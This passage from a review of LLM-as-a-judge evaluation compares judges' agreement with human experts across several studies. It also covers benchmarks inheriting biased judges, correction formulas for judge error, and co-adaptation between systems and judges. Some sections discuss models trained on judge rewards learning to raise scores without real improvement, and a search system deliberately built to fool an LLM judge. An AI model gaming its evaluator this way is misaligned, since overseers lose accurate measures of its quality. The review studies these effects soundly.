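Tied scores probably explain why the 30% is so far below the 50% expected from guessing, because a tie never matches the scientist's preference. A judge that tied 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also get 30%.

Other automatic measures did no better than chance on novelty. They included the share of word sequences in a hypothesis that do not appear in the problem description, the distance between the neural representations of the two texts, and how improbable the hypothesis's wording is under language models. Three leading reward models, which developers train to score outputs as people would, chose correctly 47% to 55% of the time across novelty, feasibility and probability.

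When asked directly, the judges did better, scoring 53% to 61% across the three qualities. With 5,000 pairs, 61% is clearly above chance. But the judges' preferences changed when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning, so these results depend on the wording.

It is unclear how far below an expert this is, because only one scientist rated each set of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues took their human comparison from reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, where independent reviewers preferred the same paper 61.0% of the time. As with the AI Scientist, the human figure comes from different people doing a different task. Taken at face value, it is about the same as the best judge's 59% to 61% in direct comparisons.

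The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on some of the scientists' ratings. On biology hypotheses it had not seen, the model matched the scientists 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. This is better evidence that the general-purpose judges missed part of a predictable pattern in the ratings.

The judges also scored AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias. It may well be one, but the scientists rated only the AI-written hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the judges were wrong.

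### Studies that found expert-level agreement

Three other studies from 2026 reported much more favourable results. Each proposed a system for generating research ideas and tested the judge because the evaluation of that system relied on it.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, had two experts score 50 machine-learning proposals from nine systems on seven qualities. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 on average. The three best of five LLM judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the experts' scores.

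*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three experts score 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 areas of AI research. Averaged over six qualities, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other, and scores from GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores. The weakest of the five LLM judges, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Both experts and judges agreed least on soundness, the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

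The third study, *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), tested its judge on short research reports that an automated system wrote after running experiments. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI each compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also chose the same report as the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

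The first two studies favour the judge in the same way as the AI Scientist's score comparison, if the experts' scores in the InsightPro study were also averages. The same formula gives an estimate of how well one more expert would have done against the same average:

| Study | Experts with each other | Best judge with the average | One more expert with the average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, ICLR papers | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
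| Liu and colleagues, IdeaScientist | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Liu and colleagues, InsightPro | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

On this comparison, the best judges are a little below an expert. The gaps are small, and the samples are too small to measure them well. For example, with 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 on a single quality has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.72.

The comparison by Artiles and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since both of its figures describe agreement with one expert. But with only ten pairs, the interval around the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Artiles and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to compare short research ideas, which this test did not cover. In those comparisons, GPT-5.5 ranked ideas from Gemini above those from Claude, while human raters in the same study scored Claude's ideas higher (4.03 against 3.68). The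 two measures were based on slightly different questions, and the human scores cover only ten ideas per system, so the disagreement is a reason for caution rather than evidence that the judge was wrong.

The scores may also be too high or too low overall, which a correlation does not show. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-6 Astra gave the ideas from InsightPro's best set-up an average importance score of 4.18, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 3.26. Only GPT-6 Astra was compared with the experts, and it may have overrated its own work, since it had written all 72 ideas.

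### Close scores and different rankings

A fourth study from 2026, *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues), found that the same LLM judge could look better or worse than a human reviewer depending on the measure. Thirty-five student teams, some of which had worked with AI, each submitted a first draft and a revision of a one-page proposal, for a total of 70. Human reviewers and four LLM judges scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and ranked those on the same research question against each other.

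GPT-4.1's scores differed from the reviewers' mean by 0.48 points on average, less than the 0.57 for an individual reviewer. But its ranking of the proposals agreed less with the panel's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.42 against 0.57 for an individual reviewer. It picked the panel's top proposal for 55% of the questions, while an individual reviewer did so for 70%.

Scores near the middle of the scale can explain this pattern. If most proposals deserve a 3 or a 4, a judge that gives every proposal 3.5 will rarely be far off, but its scores can't show which is best. Another judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, came close to this. Its average error was almost the same as a human reviewer's (0.58), but its ranking was nearly unrelated to the panel's (tau of 0.02). Not every LLM judge is too generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored proposals 0.83 points too low on average, though it ranked them much better than Qwen did.

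The human lead in ranking is probably smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues compared each reviewer with a panel average that apparently included that reviewer's own scores, which raises the correlation. In a panel of three, a reviewer whose scores were unrelated to the other two reviewers' scores would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with this average, the same as the figure reported for individual reviewers. GPT-4.1's scores were not part of the average, so its correlation of 0.42 was not raised in this way.

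GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to proposals from teams that had worked with AI, while the human reviewers' scores for the two groups were almost the same (a difference of 0.04 points). This could inflate the apparent benefit of AI assistance in a study that relied on GPT-4.1 as the judge. However, AI-assisted and unassisted teams worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have scored the AI-assisted teams' proposals higher because of their questions.

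### Why the results differ

The difference between a correlation of 0.35 in one study and 0.59 in another is large. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two raters whose scores have a correlation of *r* prefer the same item in a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs, which is 61% for 0.35 and 70% for 0.59.

Stronger judges explain some of the gap. On the same 72 ideas, moving from Qwen3.8-27B to GPT-6 Astra raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.59. Bao and colleagues used models from 2025, and their best judge was the one that could search the literature. But a newer model isn't always a better judge, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the student proposals less well than the older GPT-4.1. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the scientists' ratings would be the most direct way to find out how much of the gap is due to the judge, but no one has done this.

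Sample size explains less of the gap between 0.59 and 0.35. Even the lower end of the interval around 0.59 is above 0.35, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Small samples do make the favourable results uncertain, and they are the main reason to doubt that judges have fully matched experts.

Another part of the gap comes from how many people rated each item. Bao and colleagues compared the judges with one scientist's rating of each item. If the 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra is a correlation with the average of three experts, its correlation with a single expert would be about 0.50. Scientists also differ in how harshly they rate, so two of them may give different scores to equally good hypotheses. This lowers a correlation across thousands of raters, but not one across a few experts who all rated the same items. The direct comparisons avoid this problem because each pair came from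 one scientist, but the judges still reached only 53% to 61% on them.

How well a judge agrees with experts probably also depends on what they are judging. Each scientist saw five short hypotheses that answered the same question. The favourable studies used longer proposals from six to nine different systems, and both people and models can easily see that some of these were more complete and detailed than others. When the InsightPro researchers expanded their short ideas into full proposals without changing the core idea, the judges' average score for soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 for the best set-up, while the score for importance fell slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness and overall quality depend mainly on how detailed the description is. A judge could therefore agree with experts on a mixed set of proposals partly because both prefer detail.

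The experts also differed. Bao and colleagues asked scientists about follow-ups to their own papers, and few people could better judge whether such hypotheses were likely to be true. The scientists also gave higher probability ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own, a preference that could not be inferred from the research question alone. Giving the judges the scientist's own ideas improved agreement in most cases. The three InsightPro experts rated ideas from 12 areas and were probably not specialists in all of them. Judges may agree more easily with well-informed general readers than with the people who did the research.

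Averaging over several criteria can hide a weak result, such as the one for soundness, but it doesn't explain the gap. The highest correlation that Bao and colleagues found on any single quality was well below the averages in the favourable studies.

### Other tasks

The gap between judges and people varies just as much outside research evaluation. The collection that Bavaresco and colleagues used to test 11 models on 20 datasets is called JUDGE-BENCH (it is unrelated to JudgeBench, the test of correct answers that appeared earlier). For some of the datasets, they also estimated how well one human rater agreed with the combined human ratings, which gives a human level to compare the judge with. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

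| What the judge assessed | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of cooking recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries* | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| English-to-German translation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of casual conversation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations* | −0.24 | 0.27 |

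(Rows with an asterisk show Cohen's kappa, and the others show Spearman's correlation.)

GPT-4o did better than a typical human rater on recipes and about as well on summaries. It did far worse than a typical rater on casual conversation, although people agreed well enough to show that the task was possible. The human figures may be slightly too high because a rater's own labels can be part of the combined rating, but this could not explain a gap of 0.39.

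Many models answered the medical safety questions with explanations instead of labels, and the researchers replaced those answers with random labels. This partly caused the near-zero agreement mentioned earlier, which is therefore weak evidence about the models' medical judgment. Random labels can't explain the negative kappa for safety in chatbot conversations, where GPT-4o disagreed with people more often than expected by chance.

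All the models also agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. This is a problem because researchers mostly use judges on machine-written text. Asking the judge to reason step by step or giving it examples did not reliably improve agreement.

These models date from 2024, and few newer tests both compare judges with specialists and measure how well the specialists agree with each other. The software-engineering comparisons described earlier are among the best, and they too found gaps ranging from slight to large.

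Some judges are therefore far below human experts on particular tasks, as GPT-4o is on casual conversation. So are judges whose scores hardly separate good ideas from bad ones, if a researcher needs those scores to reject weak ideas. For the best recent judges on machine-learning proposals, the evidence suggests a small gap or none. Nobody can say how large the gap is on the scientists' hypotheses until a second expert rates them.

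An LLM judge that matches human experts may still not be accurate enough to choose between individual ideas. The experts recruited by Si and colleagues could tell the proposals other experts rated best from those they rated worst only 56% of the time, so a judge that did equally well would be wrong on 44% of them.

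## How an unchecked judge affects later papers

An error in one paper's evaluation can spread to later papers that reuse its judge or build on its results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the changes that researchers propose are real improvements, and a judge approves 60% of the real ones and 40% of the rest. Out of 100 proposed changes, it approves 30 real improvements and 20 others, so 60% of approved changes are real improvements. If a later system combines three independent approved changes, all three are real improvements 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

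The reliability of the judge's approvals depends on how many proposals are good to begin with. If one in five is a real improvement, a change the judge approves is a real improvement 27% of the time, and three approved changes are all real improvements 2% of the time. A system that combines the three may still work, since a useless change often does no harm. But its developers will be wrong about why it works, and other teams may spend months refining a change that does nothing.

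Repeating the test with the same judge doesn't help if its errors come from a stable bias. A judge that approved a useless change because it made the answers sound more confident will approve it again, so a repeat approval leaves the chance that a change is a real improvement at 60%. Approval from a second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would raise that chance to 69%. But judges often share errors. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) attributes some of the agreement between judges to a shared preference for surface features, and reports that giving judges the same rubric structure can inflate their agreement further.

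### Adopting a benchmark together with its judge

A benchmark for open-ended answers usually comes with a judge, a prompt and a baseline model. To keep their scores comparable with earlier ones, later papers adopt all three and inherit any errors in them. According to *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025), more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization (training a model on comparisons between answers) report results only from AlpacaEval. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

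AlpacaEval's developers reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. But the models in that comparison differed greatly in quality, while a paper on a new training method usually compares two models that are nearly the same. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated the agreement using only pairs of models with close scores. They counted a pair as close if the gap was below the typical improvement in recent papers, which was 2 points on most benchmarks and 0.5 points on MT-Bench. These are the values of Kendall's tau with the Chatbot Arena ranking:

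| Benchmark | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.20 means that the benchmark and the human voters order about 60% of the close pairs the same way. In the illustration, an approved change is also a real improvement about 60% of the time, which is not an unrealistically low figure for small gains on a popular benchmark.

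Some of this drop would occur even with an unbiased judge. With 805 prompts, an AlpacaEval win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, almost as large as the gap itself. Chatbot Arena's own ranking of two nearly equal models is also uncertain. The result therefore shows that a gain of less than 2 points on AlpacaEval is weak evidence of an improvement, but not that the judges are biased. Xu and colleagues chose the close pairs by score alone and did not report separate results for models built on the same base model. Most method papers compare such models, and a judge might do better or worse on them.

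The baseline model also causes errors. Xu and colleagues took human votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked models only by how often they beat one particular model, as AlpacaEval does. The tau between this ranking and the official one ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, depending on which model they chose. The lowest value came from the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline. But changing the baseline did not solve the problem. They tried 20 other baselines on AlpacaEval, sorted into four quality tiers, and the average tau for close pairs was at most 0.14 in every tier.

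A team can check whether its gain is real by asking people to compare the old and new models' answers to a sample of prompts. AlpacaEval's wide use and its low agreement on close pairs were observed rather than simulated. But Xu and colleagues did not check which published gains were false.

### Citing an old agreement figure

Authors who choose their own judge sometimes cite an earlier validation instead of doing a new one. The best-known example is GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench, which was over 80%. In citing it, they assume the judge will be as accurate on their own task.

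One example is *Simplifying Requirements Engineering in the Context of the LGPD* (2026), in which researchers had language models write software requirements that take account of Brazil's data-protection law. They chose Llama 3.3 70B as the judge because an earlier paper had recommended it for answer relevance and context relevance. To simplify the evaluation, they then used it for all their other metrics as well. Two specialists in the law validated the reference answers given to the judge, which is a valuable safeguard, but this validation did not cover the judge's verdicts.

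A judge that rates one quality well may rate another poorly, even on the same texts. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a summary was grounded in its source, but one of the worst judges of whether it was complete. In software engineering, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that large LLM judges did about as well as conventional metrics on generated code, but on summaries of code, the judges' correlation with human scores rarely reached 0.3 and was sometimes negative.

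An agreement figure may also not hold for a different group of human raters, even with the same judge, task and texts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so a paper could truthfully cite either number as the judge's agreement with people.

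The judge predicted the crowdworkers' ratings poorly, and neither a poor judge nor careless crowdworkers fits the data well as an explanation. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest raised the correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed at or below 0.05. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other, with a correlation of about 0.62 between one crowdworker and the average of the rest.

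The two groups seem to have rated different things. The summarization system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which news article was being summarized. Their ratings are consistent but nearly useless for ranking summarization systems, and a standard reliability check would not reveal this. Narayanan tested one dataset and one family of models, and could not identify the cause of the difference. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also had a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

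New human labels would reveal when an agreement figure from an earlier paper doesn't hold for a new task, provided they come from the kind of people whose judgment matters for that task. Some papers check one judge but rely on an earlier paper's validation of another. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research proposals and evaluated them with three LLM judges. For the judge that sorted proposals by type of idea, they cited a kappa of 0.84 from an earlier paper. For the other two, they had two people evaluate a subset of the proposals. These judges agreed with the two people 77% of the time on likely impact and 72% on originality, while the two people agreed with each other 80% and 87% of the time.

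### Training on a judge's verdicts

Researchers also use judges to choose training data, pick the best of several outputs or reward a model during training. If a similar judge then grades the result, the model may score higher because it has learned to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. If so, anyone who uses the model or trains on its output inherits the judge's preferences.

Kargupta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to reward proposals during training, partly for how far their ideas departed from earlier work. GPT-5.1 then compared the trained models' proposals for originality with reference proposals that it had itself reconstructed from the records and publications of funded grants. The smaller of the two trained models won 56% of these comparisons, whereas an untrained model of the same size won under 3%.

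GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 come from the same company and assessed similar qualities, so some of the gain may reflect shared preferences. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because SciJudge, a model trained to predict which papers will receive more citations, preferred the trained model's proposals to the references 30% of the time, compared with under 1% for the untrained model's. But SciJudge is also a language model and may share some of those preferences.

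The judge's 72% agreement with people doesn't rule out inflated scores, because the disagreements may mostly favour the trained model. A better test would have people compare proposals from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores show a much larger gain than theirs, the model has probably learned to raise those scores without improving the proposals as much. Kargupta and colleagues' results show that researchers use similar judges for training and grading, but not how much this inflated the scores.

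Some evidence suggests that using the same model to write and judge does little harm by itself. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), language models answered questions from source passages in which the researchers had planted a contradictory false claim. Judges then checked the answers against the original passages. When an answer had avoided the false claim, the model that wrote it flagged a problem 4.3 percentage points less often than the other judges did. Even this small difference may not be favouritism, because the researchers' labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the false claim, while the judges checked whether the sources supported the whole answer. The experiment did not train any model on the judges' verdicts, so it can't rule out larger effects from training.

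### The dispute over relevance labels

The most detailed debate about judges inherited from earlier work comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Much of the field relies on the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST. Teams submit ranked lists of passages for a set of queries, and human assessors grade how relevant the passages are. Other researchers reuse the queries, passages and grades for years to test new systems, so a mistake in the grades can affect many papers.

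Microsoft researchers revealed that Bing had used LLMs alongside human assessors to grade relevance since late 2022, but they did not release their tool. Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur (2024) reproduced the method as free software called UMBRELA, which they hoped would become a foundation for further work. UMBRELA gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks it to grade the passage's relevance from 0 to 3.

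TREC used UMBRELA in 2024 for a task in which 19 teams submitted 77 ranked lists for each of 301 queries. UMBRELA graded passages for all of the queries, while NIST's assessors graded 27 queries without help from an LLM. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared the system rankings from the two sets of grades and found a Kendall's tau of 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform. Having people review or correct the grades did not seem to improve the agreement, so they saw no clear benefit in paying for it.

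Their study was stronger than most judge validations because the assessors were experienced and the queries were too recent for GPT-4o to have seen human grades for them in training. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. On the 27 queries, the assessors graded an average of 172 of about 330 passages per query as irrelevant, while UMBRELA graded 108 as irrelevant. The purpose of the grades was to rank the systems, and this leniency need not affect the ranking.

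Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accepted the overall correlation but rejected the conclusion. Very weak systems raise tau because they are easy to recognize. Among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA put 24% of the pairs in the opposite order. The human assessors ranked UMBRELA's top system fifth, and UMBRELA ranked theirs sixth. Xu and colleagues later found the same pattern in chatbot benchmarks. It matters for the same reason in search, where a new method usually has to beat the best existing systems.

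Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be noise, because people graded only 27 queries and the original study gave no error bars. The low tau among the top systems is therefore a good reason not to rely on UMBRELA for close comparisons, but it doesn't prove that UMBRELA is biased.

Some of the evidence of bias comes from a system that Clarke's team entered to show that UMBRELA could be fooled. The team designed it to score well with an LLM judge, and it ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgments but 28th under the human assessors'.

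### When the ranker is also the judge

This problem can arise even when developers don't cheat. Grading a passage's relevance and deciding how high to rank it are almost the same task, so a good judge can also be a useful part of a search system. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA this way. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored them twice, once with the human grades and once with the same UMBRELA grades.

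According to the human grades, re-sorting consistently made the systems better. But it also made UMBRELA a worse judge of them, as these values of tau between the two rankings show:

| Systems compared | Original results | Re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-sorted systems, tau was −0.40, so UMBRELA put seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

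The inflated scores are the clearest result. The changes in ranking are harder to interpret, because sorting every system's results by the same grades also makes the systems more alike. Differences of a few hundredths between the best systems on 27 queries could easily be noise, so the negative tau for the top five means little. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement existed before the re-sorting. The simulation is an extreme case, since the systems had access to the exact grades used to score them.

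Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested a less extreme version, in which the ranker and the judge were different models. They took the 100 passages that a keyword search had found for each of 97 older TREC queries. Several LLM-based rankers re-sorted these passages, and the researchers also built "oracle" rankings from the human grades. The perfect oracle put the passages in exactly the order of their human grades, and others contained deliberate mistakes. These are some of the scores for the 2019 queries, on a scale from 0 to 1:

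| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| RankT5, a smaller model trained to rank | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.71 |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, both LLM-based rankers beat the perfect oracle, which ranks by human grades. Balog and colleagues conclude that LLM judges have a substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers. They may be right, but scoring the oracle with those same human grades favours it. The oracle would probably also have scored lower with grades from a second group of people, and collecting those grades would show how much of the reversal comes from the judge.

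The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also ordered some pairs of rankings wrongly when the differences were small. The six oracle rankings all differed significantly from one another under the human grades, but the judge put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on the 2019 queries and one on the 2020 queries. A preference for LLM-based rankers can't explain these errors, since none of the six used an LLM.

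Balog and colleagues found no sign that their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was biased towards AI-written text. It did not grade passages higher when Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten them. If the judge does favour LLM-based rankers, that is probably because they rank highly the same passages it would grade highly, rather than because of how the passages are written.

### When systems and judges adapt to each other

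In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz describes how such effects could build up across a whole field, a process she calls the co-adaptation spiral. Researchers validate a judge on systems that don't contain one. Developers then add the same or a similar judge to their systems because it really does improve the results. As more developers do this, systems become less like the ones the judge was validated on, and its scores increasingly measure how closely a system follows the judge. Eventually, researchers and companies may adopt worse systems because they score better.

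The validation was correct when the researchers did it, but it becomes outdated as the systems change. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that a judge that picks out the best systems of one period may not recognize the best of the next. Nick Craswell of Microsoft co-wrote both that paper and the study on the other side of this dispute, which reported that UMBRELA could replace human grades.

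Dietz also expects judges to reach a ceiling. A judge can detect only the differences that its own knowledge covers. Once all the leading systems meet its standard, its scores no longer show which is best, even if people can still tell.

Common remedies may not last. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for judging, or combining several judges and leaving out any related to the system under test. But developers can also build panels of judges and varied prompts into their systems, as Dietz points out. They can't build in human judgments that haven't been made yet, so Dietz recommends collecting new human labels on current systems in every evaluation cycle. She also advises giving judges narrow questions and using human-written material that a language model could not guess.

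Dietz's account is a position paper, and Clarke and Dietz's simulation supports two of its steps, that adding a judge can make a search system better and that the same judge then overrates the system. Dietz only argues for the later steps, in which a whole field drifts and adopts inferior systems. Measuring the agreement between UMBRELA and human assessors on each year's new systems would test them. If Dietz is right, agreement will fall, especially on systems that use LLM judges.

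### A false 32-point effect

Errors in test data can also carry over from one experiment to the next, even when the judge works correctly. Ballı (2026) describes a case from his own research in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*. He tested how well LLM judges could tell a faithful answer from a false one in Turkish and English. A DeepSeek model wrote both answers to each question in the Turkish test, and the English test used an existing benchmark.

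One judge, GLM-5.2, picked the faithful answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in Turkish. The gap appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in technical reports on the GLM models, which suggested that the models were trained on relatively little text in languages other than Chinese and English. He then ran a controlled experiment where Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM's accuracy was 100% on Gemini's answers and 61% on a matching set of DeepSeek's. This seemed to show an interaction between the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them, and Ballı made it his main finding.

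Then Ballı read some of the answers. His program had used the same five-token limit for writing answers as for judging them, which is enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but not for a sentence. The limit had cut off 81% of DeepSeek's false answers partway through an opening phrase such as "of course". Another 12% were identical to the faithful answer, so no judge could have told them apart, and the rest were other fragments. The Gemini answers had gone through a different part of the program, which had no such limit. When Ballı corrected the limit and generated the answers again, GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's answers was 100%.

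The larger sample, the explanation and the controlled experiment made a false result more convincing because each relied on the broken answers or on the wrong assumption that both models had been free to write full ones. An ordinary validation of the judge would probably have exposed the fault, since anyone labeling the items by hand would have seen within minutes that the answers were incomplete.

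Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 generated items for each condition before calculating any results. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, but at a fault rate of 10% it takes 44. A program can do some of this checking if the false answers come from a fixed rule, such as changing a number in a correct sentence. Ballı left 20 of 50 sentences unchanged as a test, and a simple text comparison found all 20.

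Ballı caught his own mistake, and none of these studies traced a judge's error through the later papers that cited the result, so they can't show how often such errors spread or how much harm they do. To find out, researchers could start with published gains that rest on an unchecked judge and have people compare the old and new systems again. If a gain disappeared, they could remove the useless change from the later systems that had adopted it and see which of those systems' results still held.

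## Correcting a reported score for the judge's errors

Researchers can still get an accurate score from a judge that makes mistakes if they know how often it makes each kind of mistake and adjust the score accordingly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this for a judge that marks each answer correct or incorrect.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the formula

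The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge accepts 450 of the correct answers and 100 of the wrong ones, so the reported score is 55% when the true score is 50%.

If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judged score p is

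p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

The first term is the correct answers the judge accepts, and the second is the wrong answers it lets through. Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

In the example, the corrected score is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7, or 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

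The same judge can overrate one system and underrate another. Lee and colleagues' main example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which gives too high a score to any system whose true score is below 75% and too low a score to any system above that. A system that gets 30% right scores 48%, and one that gets 90% right scores 84%, so the measured gap is 36 points when the true gap is 60.

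### Why the corrected score is less certain

Researchers estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, in which each answer has both a human label and a judge's verdict. If people marked 100 of these answers correct and the judge accepted 90 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 0.9. Another 100 answers might have given 0.85 or 0.94, and this uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

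[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set.

With 1,000 judged answers, the raw score of 55% has a 95% margin of error of 3.1 points, so the interval wrongly excludes the true score of 50%. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the corrected score of 50% has a margin of 8.3 points. Even unlimited judge verdicts would only reduce that margin to 7 points. Reducing it much further would require more human labels.

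The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, matters even more, because the correction magnifies errors as this value approaches zero. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. At 0.1, a one-point error in the judged score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score. At zero, the formula is undefined, because the verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct. Some real judges come fairly close to zero, with a denominator of about 0.2 for those that approved almost all feedback on students' Python programs.

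Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set. The correction reduced the average error for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### How a shared correction can widen a false gap

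Comparing two systems is riskier than scoring one, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Suppose systems A and B both answer half the questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is 0.8 on A but 0.6 on B.

| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
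| Judge's score | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 0.7 | 42% | 58% | 17 points |

Correcting each system with its own calibration data removes the false gap, but pooling the data enlarges it. Pooling applies the same error rates to both systems, so the correction divides the gap between their judged scores by q0 + q1 − 1. This is right if the judge's error rates are the same for both, because its errors then shrink every gap by that factor. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would show a true improvement of 10 points as 8.5. If the error rates differ, the correction enlarges the false part of the gap along with the real part.

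*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true scores. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the judge put Qwen 12.7 points ahead, largely because it accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates widened Qwen's lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Correcting each model with its own error rates nearly eliminated the false gap, but the interval ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's, because q0 + q1 − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma.

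Fiedler recommends checking whether q0 + q1 − 1 differs between the systems before sharing a calibration set, but passing this check is not enough. On maths questions, that difference was not statistically clear and the two models were almost equally good, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

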